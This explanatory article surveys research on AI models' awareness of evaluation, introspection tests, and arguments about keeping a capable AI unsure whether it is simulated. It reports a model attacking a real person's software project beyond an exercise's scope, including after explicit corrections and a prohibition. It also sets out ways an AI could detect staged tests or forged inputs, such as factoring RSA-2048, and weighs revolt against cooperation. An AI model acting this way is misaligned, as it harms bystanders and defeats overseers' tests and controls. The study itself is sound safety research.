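A tester can also tell the model that the situation is real. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, did this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. They combined programming questions with paragraphs that GPT-5 had written in the style of either AI researchers or ordinary users, then asked several models whether they were being evaluated. Even when told that they were deployed, the models answered that they were being evaluated with a probability of 15–55%. Across all the system prompts, the researchers' style, with its technical terms and citations, raised this probability by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models that reason before answering suspected a test 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions of the same models that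 don't.

The models were right to doubt what they had been told, since this was a test. But suspicion helps a model spot tests only if it is higher in tests than in real use, and the experiment had no real conversations for comparison. Writing style is a weak clue, because AI researchers use these models for ordinary work too. The results do show that a sentence in the system prompt is not enough to convince a model.

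Some models misbehave more when told that they are deployed. Many researchers think these models hide bad intentions during tests, but Baek and colleagues also argue that if the models suspect a test in both cases, they may instead be behaving as researchers seem to expect. The argument assumes that a scheming model always acts on its suspicion, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated one might not.

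### Artificial camera images

Robot simulators produce cruder forgeries. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) put six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in control of a simulated robot arm, using computer-generated camera images that were not photorealistic. Each task paired a harmless-sounding instruction with a danger in the scene. For example, the robot had to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box.

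The models rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated. Among dangerous episodes with visible reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step and 19% of those where it gave a single answer. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The models may have noticed more than they wrote. Alt ran them at a low reasoning setting, the GPT models seldom returned any reasoning, and a model controlling a robot has little reason to comment on image quality. The task seems to have made the models more suspicious than the images did. In early versions, models often suspected a test when the danger appeared immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless jobs first. Suspicion may also affect behaviour, since DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others.

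In one task, the artificial scene included a mug that was only a picture on a monitor. When a text log described the mug as "on the screen", most models took this to mean that it was standing on the monitor, and the robot wrongly reached for it in 50 of 60 runs. With camera images, the number fell to 30. The Claude and GPT models could see from the images that the mug was a picture, but they seldom mentioned that the whole image was artificial.

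### Real people taken for simulations

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise at the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model reached this conclusion.

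The idea that the maintainer was simulated had some basis, because such exercises often have simulated parts, but the reasons Mythos 5 gave were much worse. When the researchers repeatedly asked it whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file called CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign of a staged target in 90% of its answers. Many human programmers have such a file, so it is hardly evidence either way. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12%, it took the year 2026 as a sign that the clock was false. In a few answers, it even treated agreement between independent sources about dates as a sign of a good simulation, although such agreement is, if anything, evidence that the world is real.

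Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless errors would presumably have gone both ways. Mythos 5 also made these errors more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. In later reconstructions, the further it went with the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. But Claude Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from 25 of these runs and found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and in favour of a link in only one.

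The researchers hypothesize that the models engage in *motivated reasoning*, settling on whichever conclusion lets them finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was bad. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers don't know the details of the training.

The researchers also compared what Mythos 5 said with what it did. They restarted it from a summary of its earlier work and inserted up to sixteen corrections, including that the maintainer was outside the exercise and that the internet connection was live. After about four corrections, it usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to work, it continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen corrections. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs after the researchers added a section that explicitly forbade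 the attack. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued when, if asked, they would have said that doing so would harm real people.

Nobody in the original incident had forged the inputs or meant to mislead the model, so it was not deceived. Calling it mistaken is more accurate but may be too generous, because a system that gives the right answer when asked and then carries on regardless may not have been acting on a false belief. If the hypothesis of motivated reasoning is right, the closest human parallel is self-deception. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest a less psychological possibility, that safety training affected the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct during long tasks.

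The reconstructions were themselves staged, so a model that called its tool results fake would have been correct. In a larger set of 100 staged exercises, GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic, though it may have defined the term differently. Even a rate that low could produce more false suspicions than correct ones if real use is far more common than testing, for the same reason that most alarms about rare forgeries are false.

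The models' reasoning in these exercises also shows why a clever check may fail. In one run, Mythos 5 examined the certificate of GitHub, a website for sharing code, and concluded that the site was real because no simulation could have the secret key that matches the certificate. That is a good argument if the computer really carried out the check, but here a language model had written the output, including the result of the check. In another run, Mythos 5 decided that the certificate and everything else on the site were simulated. Opus 5 asked whether the "ok" from its verification program was made up, but it could only investigate by running more commands, and the same simulator would write those results too.

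Anthropic's later models attacked much less often in the staged exercises, but they also recognised the exercises as alignment tests much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations a model believes are real.

### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

Researchers can also bypass a model's inputs and directly alter its *activations*, the numbers its layers pass on. This is closer to operating on someone's brain than to giving them a book of false information, so it isn't deception in the usual sense. But a model that could detect such changes could check its own state without relying on any outside channel.

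Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced a test called *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added this direction to its activations during the answer, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one later version of the method, the change to a layer's activations h is

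h → h + α × ‖h‖ × v

where v is the concept's direction, with length 1, and α is the strength. With α = 0.2, the added part is a fifth as long as the original.

A trial counted as a success only if Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the injected word and also named the concept. At the best layer and strength, it succeeded about 20% of the time, and it reported no injections in 100 trials that had none. It often noticed nothing at low strengths, and at high strengths the concept could dominate its response. For example, after one injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust.

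The table adds results from open models. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, which accepts pictures, while showing it a plain grey image. The next three rows come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), and the last from *Steering Awareness* (2025), which trained models to notice injections and tested them on new concepts.

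| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% (and names the concept) | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B with a grey image | 44.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, text only, weaker injection | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B before it was trained as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained for the task | 95.5% | 0% |

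The fifth row shows why false alarms matter, since that model reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. Wording can also cause false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document favourable to the idea of machine introspection raised Llama-3.3-70B's false-alarm rate to 97%.

Researchers disagree about what the successes mean. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes apparent detection in its yes-or-no test to the injections making the model more likely to answer yes to any question. This doesn't seem to explain Lindsey's results, because the same injections did not produce more yes answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found detection without false alarms in two open models, but the models only sometimes named the right concept. They may have detected a disturbance without identifying it.

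Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without changing its activations. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish injection from prompting. They could apparently tell that something was unusual, but not whether it came from the text or from interference with their activations.

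Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same difficulty with pictures. When they injected an object's visual direction at the points where Gemma processes the image, the model reported seeing the object in 47–49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. It reported an injection in up to 46% of trials when the changes at those points were random. When they asked it to caption real photographs, without mentioning injected thoughts, 87% of the captions included the injected object.

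## Could a far more capable AI be deceived about its inputs?

Some AI researchers have suggested keeping a dangerously capable AI in check by making it unsure whether its surroundings are real. Developers would train it in a small simulated world, move it to a larger one, and repeat this a few times. When the AI reached the real world and saw a chance to seize power, it might suspect another test and hold back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think such an AI would easily spot the lie.

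Whether they are right depends on what the deceiver wants. The deceiver may want the AI to hold one false belief at one moment, for example that a customer has paid. Another aim is lasting doubt, as in this proposal, where the AI never becomes sure that its surroundings are real. The most ambitious aim is to make the AI mistake a whole false world for the real one. Nobody can yet test any of this on an AI far more capable than today's, so the dispute rests mostly on arguments.

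### Why a false world should be hard to maintain

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that reality is large enough to explain the AI's existence. Its physical laws could produce stars, primates and computers, and the primates had reasons to build an AI. The laws of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, could not plausibly have led to an AI. Reality also contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run, while a simulated environment is usually much smaller than the AI inside it.

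A deceiver can supply part of this with little effort. An encyclopaedia in the simulated world can describe evolution, chip factories and the company that trained the AI, even though the simulation contains none of them. The AI can't detect this by reading alone, but it could ask for the result of a new experiment, or give the supposedly enormous computers a problem that only enormous computers can solve.

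The real world also responds to clever actions in ways that are hard to fake. Suppose the AI makes a stock trade that no human would have thought of, and people respond with a billion trades over the next day. A simulation's operators could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it implausible that they could fake that many intelligent reactions to a superhuman move. The AI's trade works like the random watermark that a controller adds to its commands, because a recording of an old market would not respond to it.

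Language models have made such reactions cheaper to imitate. If imitating one trader's decision cost a tenth of a cent, a billion decisions would cost a million dollars, though they would also have to be consistent with one another. The argument also depends on the AI being free to trade. If one program writes all the AI's tool results, the AI learns only what that program reports about the market.

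Yudkowsky and Soares add that reality would be the first place the AI encounters whose laws are simple enough to look like those of a whole world. A game has many arbitrary rules that make sense only if someone designed it. *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can fully carry out, makes this reasoning precise by giving each hypothesis a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of a program that produces the data. Suppose that describing a simulation of our world takes 20 bits more than describing the world alone. The simulation then starts with odds of 1 to 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But nobody knows the real number of extra bits, and an AI that knows its developers run thousands of simulations has good reason to raise those odds.

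Another page of the supplement, *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, argues that one lie conflicts with many truths. Developers might train an immature AI to believe that the Earth is flat. As it became more capable, it would notice that ships disappear over the horizon, or that the distances between three cities don't fit a flat triangle. Even if someone deleted its knowledge that the Earth is round, its general habits of noticing surprises and testing explanations would lead it back to the truth.

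The supplement's example of Eratosthenes, who calculated the Earth's circumference from shadows, shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. When the sun is directly overhead in one city, it is about 7.2 degrees from overhead in another city 800 kilometres to the north. That is a fiftieth of a circle, so the circumference is about 50 × 800 = 40,000 kilometres. But the same two measurements also fit a flat Earth with a small sun about 6,300 kilometres up. A measurement in a third city, 4,000 kilometres north of the first, would distinguish the two, because the sun would be 36 degrees from overhead on the round Earth and 32 on the flat one. An AI that knew only the first two measurements could not rule out the flat Earth, however intelligent it was.

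### What a few pictures can prove

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about how little data a superintelligence would need in *That Alien Message* (2008). He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

The claim comes with a story about a civilisation much cleverer than ours. One star brightens or dims each second, and over about seven weeks the changes form a picture of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits. After years of work, two theories remain, that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. A second picture, ten years later, rules out the grid. The people eventually conclude that they live in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens, and they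 outwit the aliens.

The aliens in the story are sending accurate pictures of their own world, with no intent to deceive, and the later pictures are meant to teach. The story is therefore about how much an intelligent observer can learn from accurate data. Even this observer could not choose between two theories after the first picture.

Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so N bits can at best single out one of 2ᴺ equally likely hypotheses. The first picture has four million bits, which makes 2ᴺ a number with more than 1.2 million digits. But if two possible worlds would send exactly the same picture, that picture cannot help to tell them apart.

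A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that a few frames of falling apples cannot even establish Newton's theory, which says that all masses attract each other. By Newton's formula, two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

With no other forces acting, each apple would move just over a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal miscalculates the acceleration and gives a distance more than ten times smaller, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which is, if anything, evidence against mutual attraction. Newton's explanation also requires an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple.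 It would seem simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

The spaceship is a particularly good example because general relativity implies that measurements in a small enough region cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, though measurements over a larger region can. Two apples half a metre apart on Earth both fall towards its centre, so they get about 80 nanometres closer together for every metre they fall. In the spaceship they would stay half a metre apart. An AI with only a webcam could not measure a change that small, but one that could order better instruments might.

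titotal illustrated the article with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. An AI that inferred general relativity from them would have been right about the universe but wrong about where the pictures came from.

titotal is arguing against a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's wording requires, namely that the AI would give these theories a high probability. An AI might well think of the right theory at once and still need experiments to confirm it. The same is true of deception. A superintelligence would presumably consider from the first frame that its inputs might be forged, but suspecting a forgery is much easier than establishing one.

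### Changing the AI's mind instead of its world

Soares grants that a deceiver could, in principle, keep a superintelligence unsure whether it is in the real world. The deceiver would have to catch every check the AI makes and falsify the result, if necessary by giving the AI false memories of successful checks.

His example relies on factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover them from their product when they are hundreds of digits long. Suppose someone tells an AI that its world contains extremely powerful computers. The AI can ask them to factor such a product, one whose factors it hasn't been told, and check the answer by multiplying. A deceiver without that computing power cannot supply the correct factors.

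The deceiver can still make the AI remember that the check succeeded. To use small numbers, the AI might remember confirming that 79 and 109 multiply to 8,633, when the true factors are 89 and 97. A suspicious AI could make many of its other activities depend on the factors. For example, it could encrypt its notes so that only the true factors unlock them and false ones produce gibberish. The deceiver would then have to put the correct text into the AI's mind, and do the same for every later plan or calculation that used the factors.

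Deceiving a far more capable AI about its inputs is very demanding, because the deceiver has to follow the thoughts of a mind cleverer than any human and repair every inconsistency before the AI notices it. The AI also expects interference, because the proposal works only if the AI knows that someone may be manipulating it. If the AI learned to think in encrypted form, the deceiver could no longer follow its thoughts.

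Soares concludes that anyone who understood an AI's mind this well could instead build one that didn't need deceiving. That seems plausible but not certain, since falsifying a mind's memories might be easier than giving it good aims. Researchers can already alter a model's activations, and the model often fails to detect the change.

The factoring check has weaknesses. If the deceiver secretly knows a fast way to factor, correct factors are no evidence of great computing power. A deceiver can also make up for slow computers by slowing down the AI. Suppose a simulated data centre should perform 10²⁰ operations a second, but the deceiver's machines can perform only 10¹⁸. Each simulated second then takes 100 real ones, and a simulated hour takes just over four days. If the deceiver pauses the AI while the machines catch up, the AI can't notice the delay unless it has contact with something that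 keeps real time. Slowing down the AI doesn't help with large enough numbers, though, because they would still take too long to factor.

Commenters on Dunning K.'s *The Reverse Basilisk*, an essay that defends the idea of keeping an AI in doubt, discuss two ways an AI could check its inputs. In the first, which a commenter credits to Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, an AI with hidden aims looks for the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Developers who cannot factor the number cannot fake this signal during training. The second favours the deceiver. If a simulation is accurate except for an error that appears only after the nth digit of pi, an AI has to compute n digits to find it, however intelligent it is.

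### Which arguments protect the AI from which deception?

The table applies each argument to the three aims:

| Argument | One false fact | Lasting doubt | Whole false world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality explains the AI's origin | No protection, since everything else can be real | Reduces doubt but cannot remove it | Exposes a crude world, but not one with a convincing history |
| Reality has more computing power than the AI | No protection | Helps if the AI can run hard computations and trust its memory of the results | Forces the deceiver to supply the computation or falsify the check |
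| Reactions to clever actions are costly to fake | Helps only if the AI can act before it decides | Helps more with each new action | Strong if the AI deals freely with many people |
| One lie conflicts with many truths | Depends on how many traces the fact leaves | Weak, because a doubt need not contradict anything | Strong if the world has gaps |

### One false fact at one moment

If everything an AI perceives is real except one line in a bank's records, the AI may correctly conclude that it lives in an enormous universe with simple laws and still be wrong about whether a customer has paid.

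The shape of the Earth leaves traces in shadows, tides and the orbits of planets, whereas a payment may leave traces only in the records of two banks. If each check has an independent 1% chance of exposing a lie, five checks will expose it about 5% of the time, and 500 checks more than 99% of the time. A deceiver will therefore prefer to lie about facts that leave few traces, and when the AI has to decide quickly.

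Even an AI with plenty of time would sometimes be right not to check. Suppose it is about to ship goods worth £10,000, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the payment record is false, so the expected loss is £10. A reliable check would be worth making at £2 but not at £50. If the only check available cost £50, a perfectly rational AI would ship the goods without it and be deceived about once in a thousand times. A more intelligent AI might think of a cheaper check, but it would gain nothing by making the expensive one.

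Thinking faster doesn't help much either if the data doesn't arrive any faster. The car that has two seconds to respond to a stop sign receives about sixty camera frames in that time, and a mind a million times faster would receive the same sixty. It could examine them far more thoroughly, but a perfect forgery would still deceive it. It might also have blind spots, as the superhuman Go programs did.

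### Lasting doubt

Keeping an AI in lasting doubt about whether its inputs are real is not strictly deception, but it is easier than convincing the AI of a false world, because the AI only has to think that it might be in a test.

Suppose an AI has discovered that nine worlds in a row were simulations. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (9 + 1) ÷ (9 + 2), or about 91%, that the tenth is one too, which is odds of 10 to 1. But the tenth world may look different. If the AI's observations there are 10,000 times as probable in reality as in any simulation its developers could have built, the odds that it is a simulation fall to 1 to 1,000.

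Whether a small doubt would restrain the AI depends on what it stands to gain. Let B be the value to the AI, by its own goals, of continuing to cooperate, and R the value of a successful revolt. If q is the probability that it is in a test, where a revolt would gain it nothing, it does better to cooperate when

B > (1 − q) × R, or equivalently q > 1 − B/R

If a revolt is worth ten times as much to the AI as cooperation, it has to be more than 90% sure it is being tested before it holds back. If cooperation already gives it 99.9% of what a revolt would, any chance above 0.1% that it is being tested is enough.

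Dunning K. thinks the AI's goals are unlikely to be directly opposed to what people want, and so expects it to compromise by pretending to be well-behaved forever while pursuing those goals as far as it can. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would gain a great deal from the resources people control, which makes R much larger than B. They also see no reason why imagined simulators would reward kindness to humans. Some might punish it instead, and the AI has no evidence about what they want.

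A commenter on the essay gives a different reason for the AI not to worry. The commenter argues that anyone intelligent enough to build a simulation that would leave a superintelligence unsure whether it is real could also find out what the AI would do by studying its program, and so would have no need to deceive it. Others in the discussion object that understanding a program may be harder than simulating a world. Present practice supports them, because developers cannot predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights, but they can replay real conversations that the model hardly distinguishes from live ones.

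Philosophers have long debated whether people should have similar doubts. Nick Bostrom argues that if advanced civilisations survive long enough to simulate large numbers of people like us, and choose to do so, then we are probably simulated ourselves. David Chalmers puts the probability of such scenarios at about 25%, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023). Godfrey-Smith does not take the possibility seriously. He doubts that anyone would have a good motive to create so many simulated people, and that experiences like ours could exist in a computer.

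Neither objection would reassure an AI much, because it already runs on a computer and its developers have an obvious motive to test it. But when judging whether it is being tested, it should count only tests that would look like what it observes, so even a million tests set in Minecraft would give it no reason to doubt that a world with working chemistry is real.

Such arguments may also undermine themselves. An AI that suspects its world is false because developers run many simulations is relying on what it has learned about developers, which may be false too if its world is. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar problem with *Boltzmann brains*, short-lived brains that some physical theories predict will form by chance, complete with false memories. The physicist Sean Carroll calls the belief that one is such a brain "cognitively unstable", because anyone who accepts it must reject the physics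 behind it. In Chalmers's version, we can then return to our ordinary view of the world.

Godfrey-Smith rejects that last step. If the physics is right, many short-lived brains are going through the same reassuring argument and reaching the wrong conclusion, so the argument cannot restore our confidence. He adds that anyone who seriously doubts the world around them should also doubt their memory, including whether they carried the 2 in a sum a moment ago. He doesn't think people can reason their way out of such complete doubt. This is a remote worry for people, but developers can edit an AI's memory, as the deceiver in Soares's example does.

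Complete doubt would also be a poor way to control an AI. An AI that distrusts everything it knows has no more reason to think cooperation is safe than to think revolt is. A narrower doubt avoids this problem. The AI can accept that the Earth, its developers and its memories are real and still know that developers often stage tasks, so it may reasonably wonder whether the bank account in front of it is staged. This doubt does not undermine the AI's evidence that developers stage tasks, and developers can sustain it with tests that resemble real work, without faking a world.

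### A whole false world

A perfect simulation might not deceive its inhabitants very much. *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (Chalmers, 2003) considers people who have always lived in a simulated world, like most of the characters in the film *The Matrix*. When one of them thinks "I am in Tucson", "Tucson" refers to the simulated city, because that is the only Tucson the person has had contact with, so the thought is true. These people may be wrong about what cities and tables are ultimately made of, but Chalmers argues that most of their everyday beliefs are correct.

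By contrast, someone who entered the simulation yesterday and thinks they are in a casino in Las Vegas is wrong, because they mean the real Las Vegas. If the person and the simulation are both new, and the person has artificial memories of a long life, their beliefs about the present are mostly true but their beliefs about the past are false.

By this reasoning, an AI trained and run entirely in a simulated world would have mostly true beliefs about its surroundings. A simulated London could deceive an AI trained on human writing, because by "London" that AI presumably means the city people have written about. But it also knows a great deal about the real city, so it would have many chances to notice mistakes in the simulation.

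In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider (2024) accepts that simulated objects are real but argues that a simulated world could still deceive on a very large scale. She imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora, which creates a world with invented laws, a fake history and a made-up religion, and fills that world's internet with disinformation. Schneider thinks that if the simulation argument is sound, the chance that we live in a world like this may be below 10% but is too serious to dismiss.

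Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that simulators can intend to deceive people without succeeding. The invented laws are the laws of the inhabitants' world, so physicists who discover them are right, unless they believe the laws also hold outside the simulation. He accepts that simulators could deceive people about many particular matters, much as misinformation does in ordinary life, but doubts that they could deceive anyone about everything.

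A deceiver therefore faces a trade-off. A complete simulation is hard to detect, but it produces few false beliefs in an AI that has always lived there. Leaving parts out produces more, because the AI believes in places and people that don't exist, but the AI can also discover the gaps.

Chalmers imagines a simulated New York with nothing beyond it to show how quickly the gaps become a problem. If someone returns from a trip to San Francisco, the simulators have to provide detailed memories of that city. If someone has a long video call with a friend in California, the simulators need something close to a full simulation of the friend, who may talk about other people. Travel and communication would soon force them to simulate much of the Earth. They could create each place only when someone visits it, which would save computing power at first, but every new detail would have to agree with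 all the earlier ones.

Simulators can avoid this growth by controlling their inhabitants' minds, for example by adjusting someone's memory whenever they are about to notice a gap. Chalmers treats this as a separate and particularly difficult sceptical problem, because it casts doubt on reasoning as well as perception. Soares thinks a deceiver would need the same method against a superintelligence.

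The other way to avoid the growth is to keep the world tiny. Chalmers thinks most simulated people would live in large simulations, even if tiny ones were a million times as common. If a large simulation contained a billion people and a tiny one only one, people in large simulations would still outnumber the others by a thousand to one. This reasoning doesn't apply to present AI systems, because a typical test contains a single model and lasts minutes or hours, and no developer has simulated a planet. An AI that suspects its world is false should therefore expect a small one and look for its limits, for instance by contacting strangers, ordering a measurement nobody has made before, or waiting a month to see whether the details still agree. The deceiver can prevent these checks by restricting what the AI may do or demanding an immediate decision, but an AI that knows how developers run tests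 may find such restrictions suspicious.
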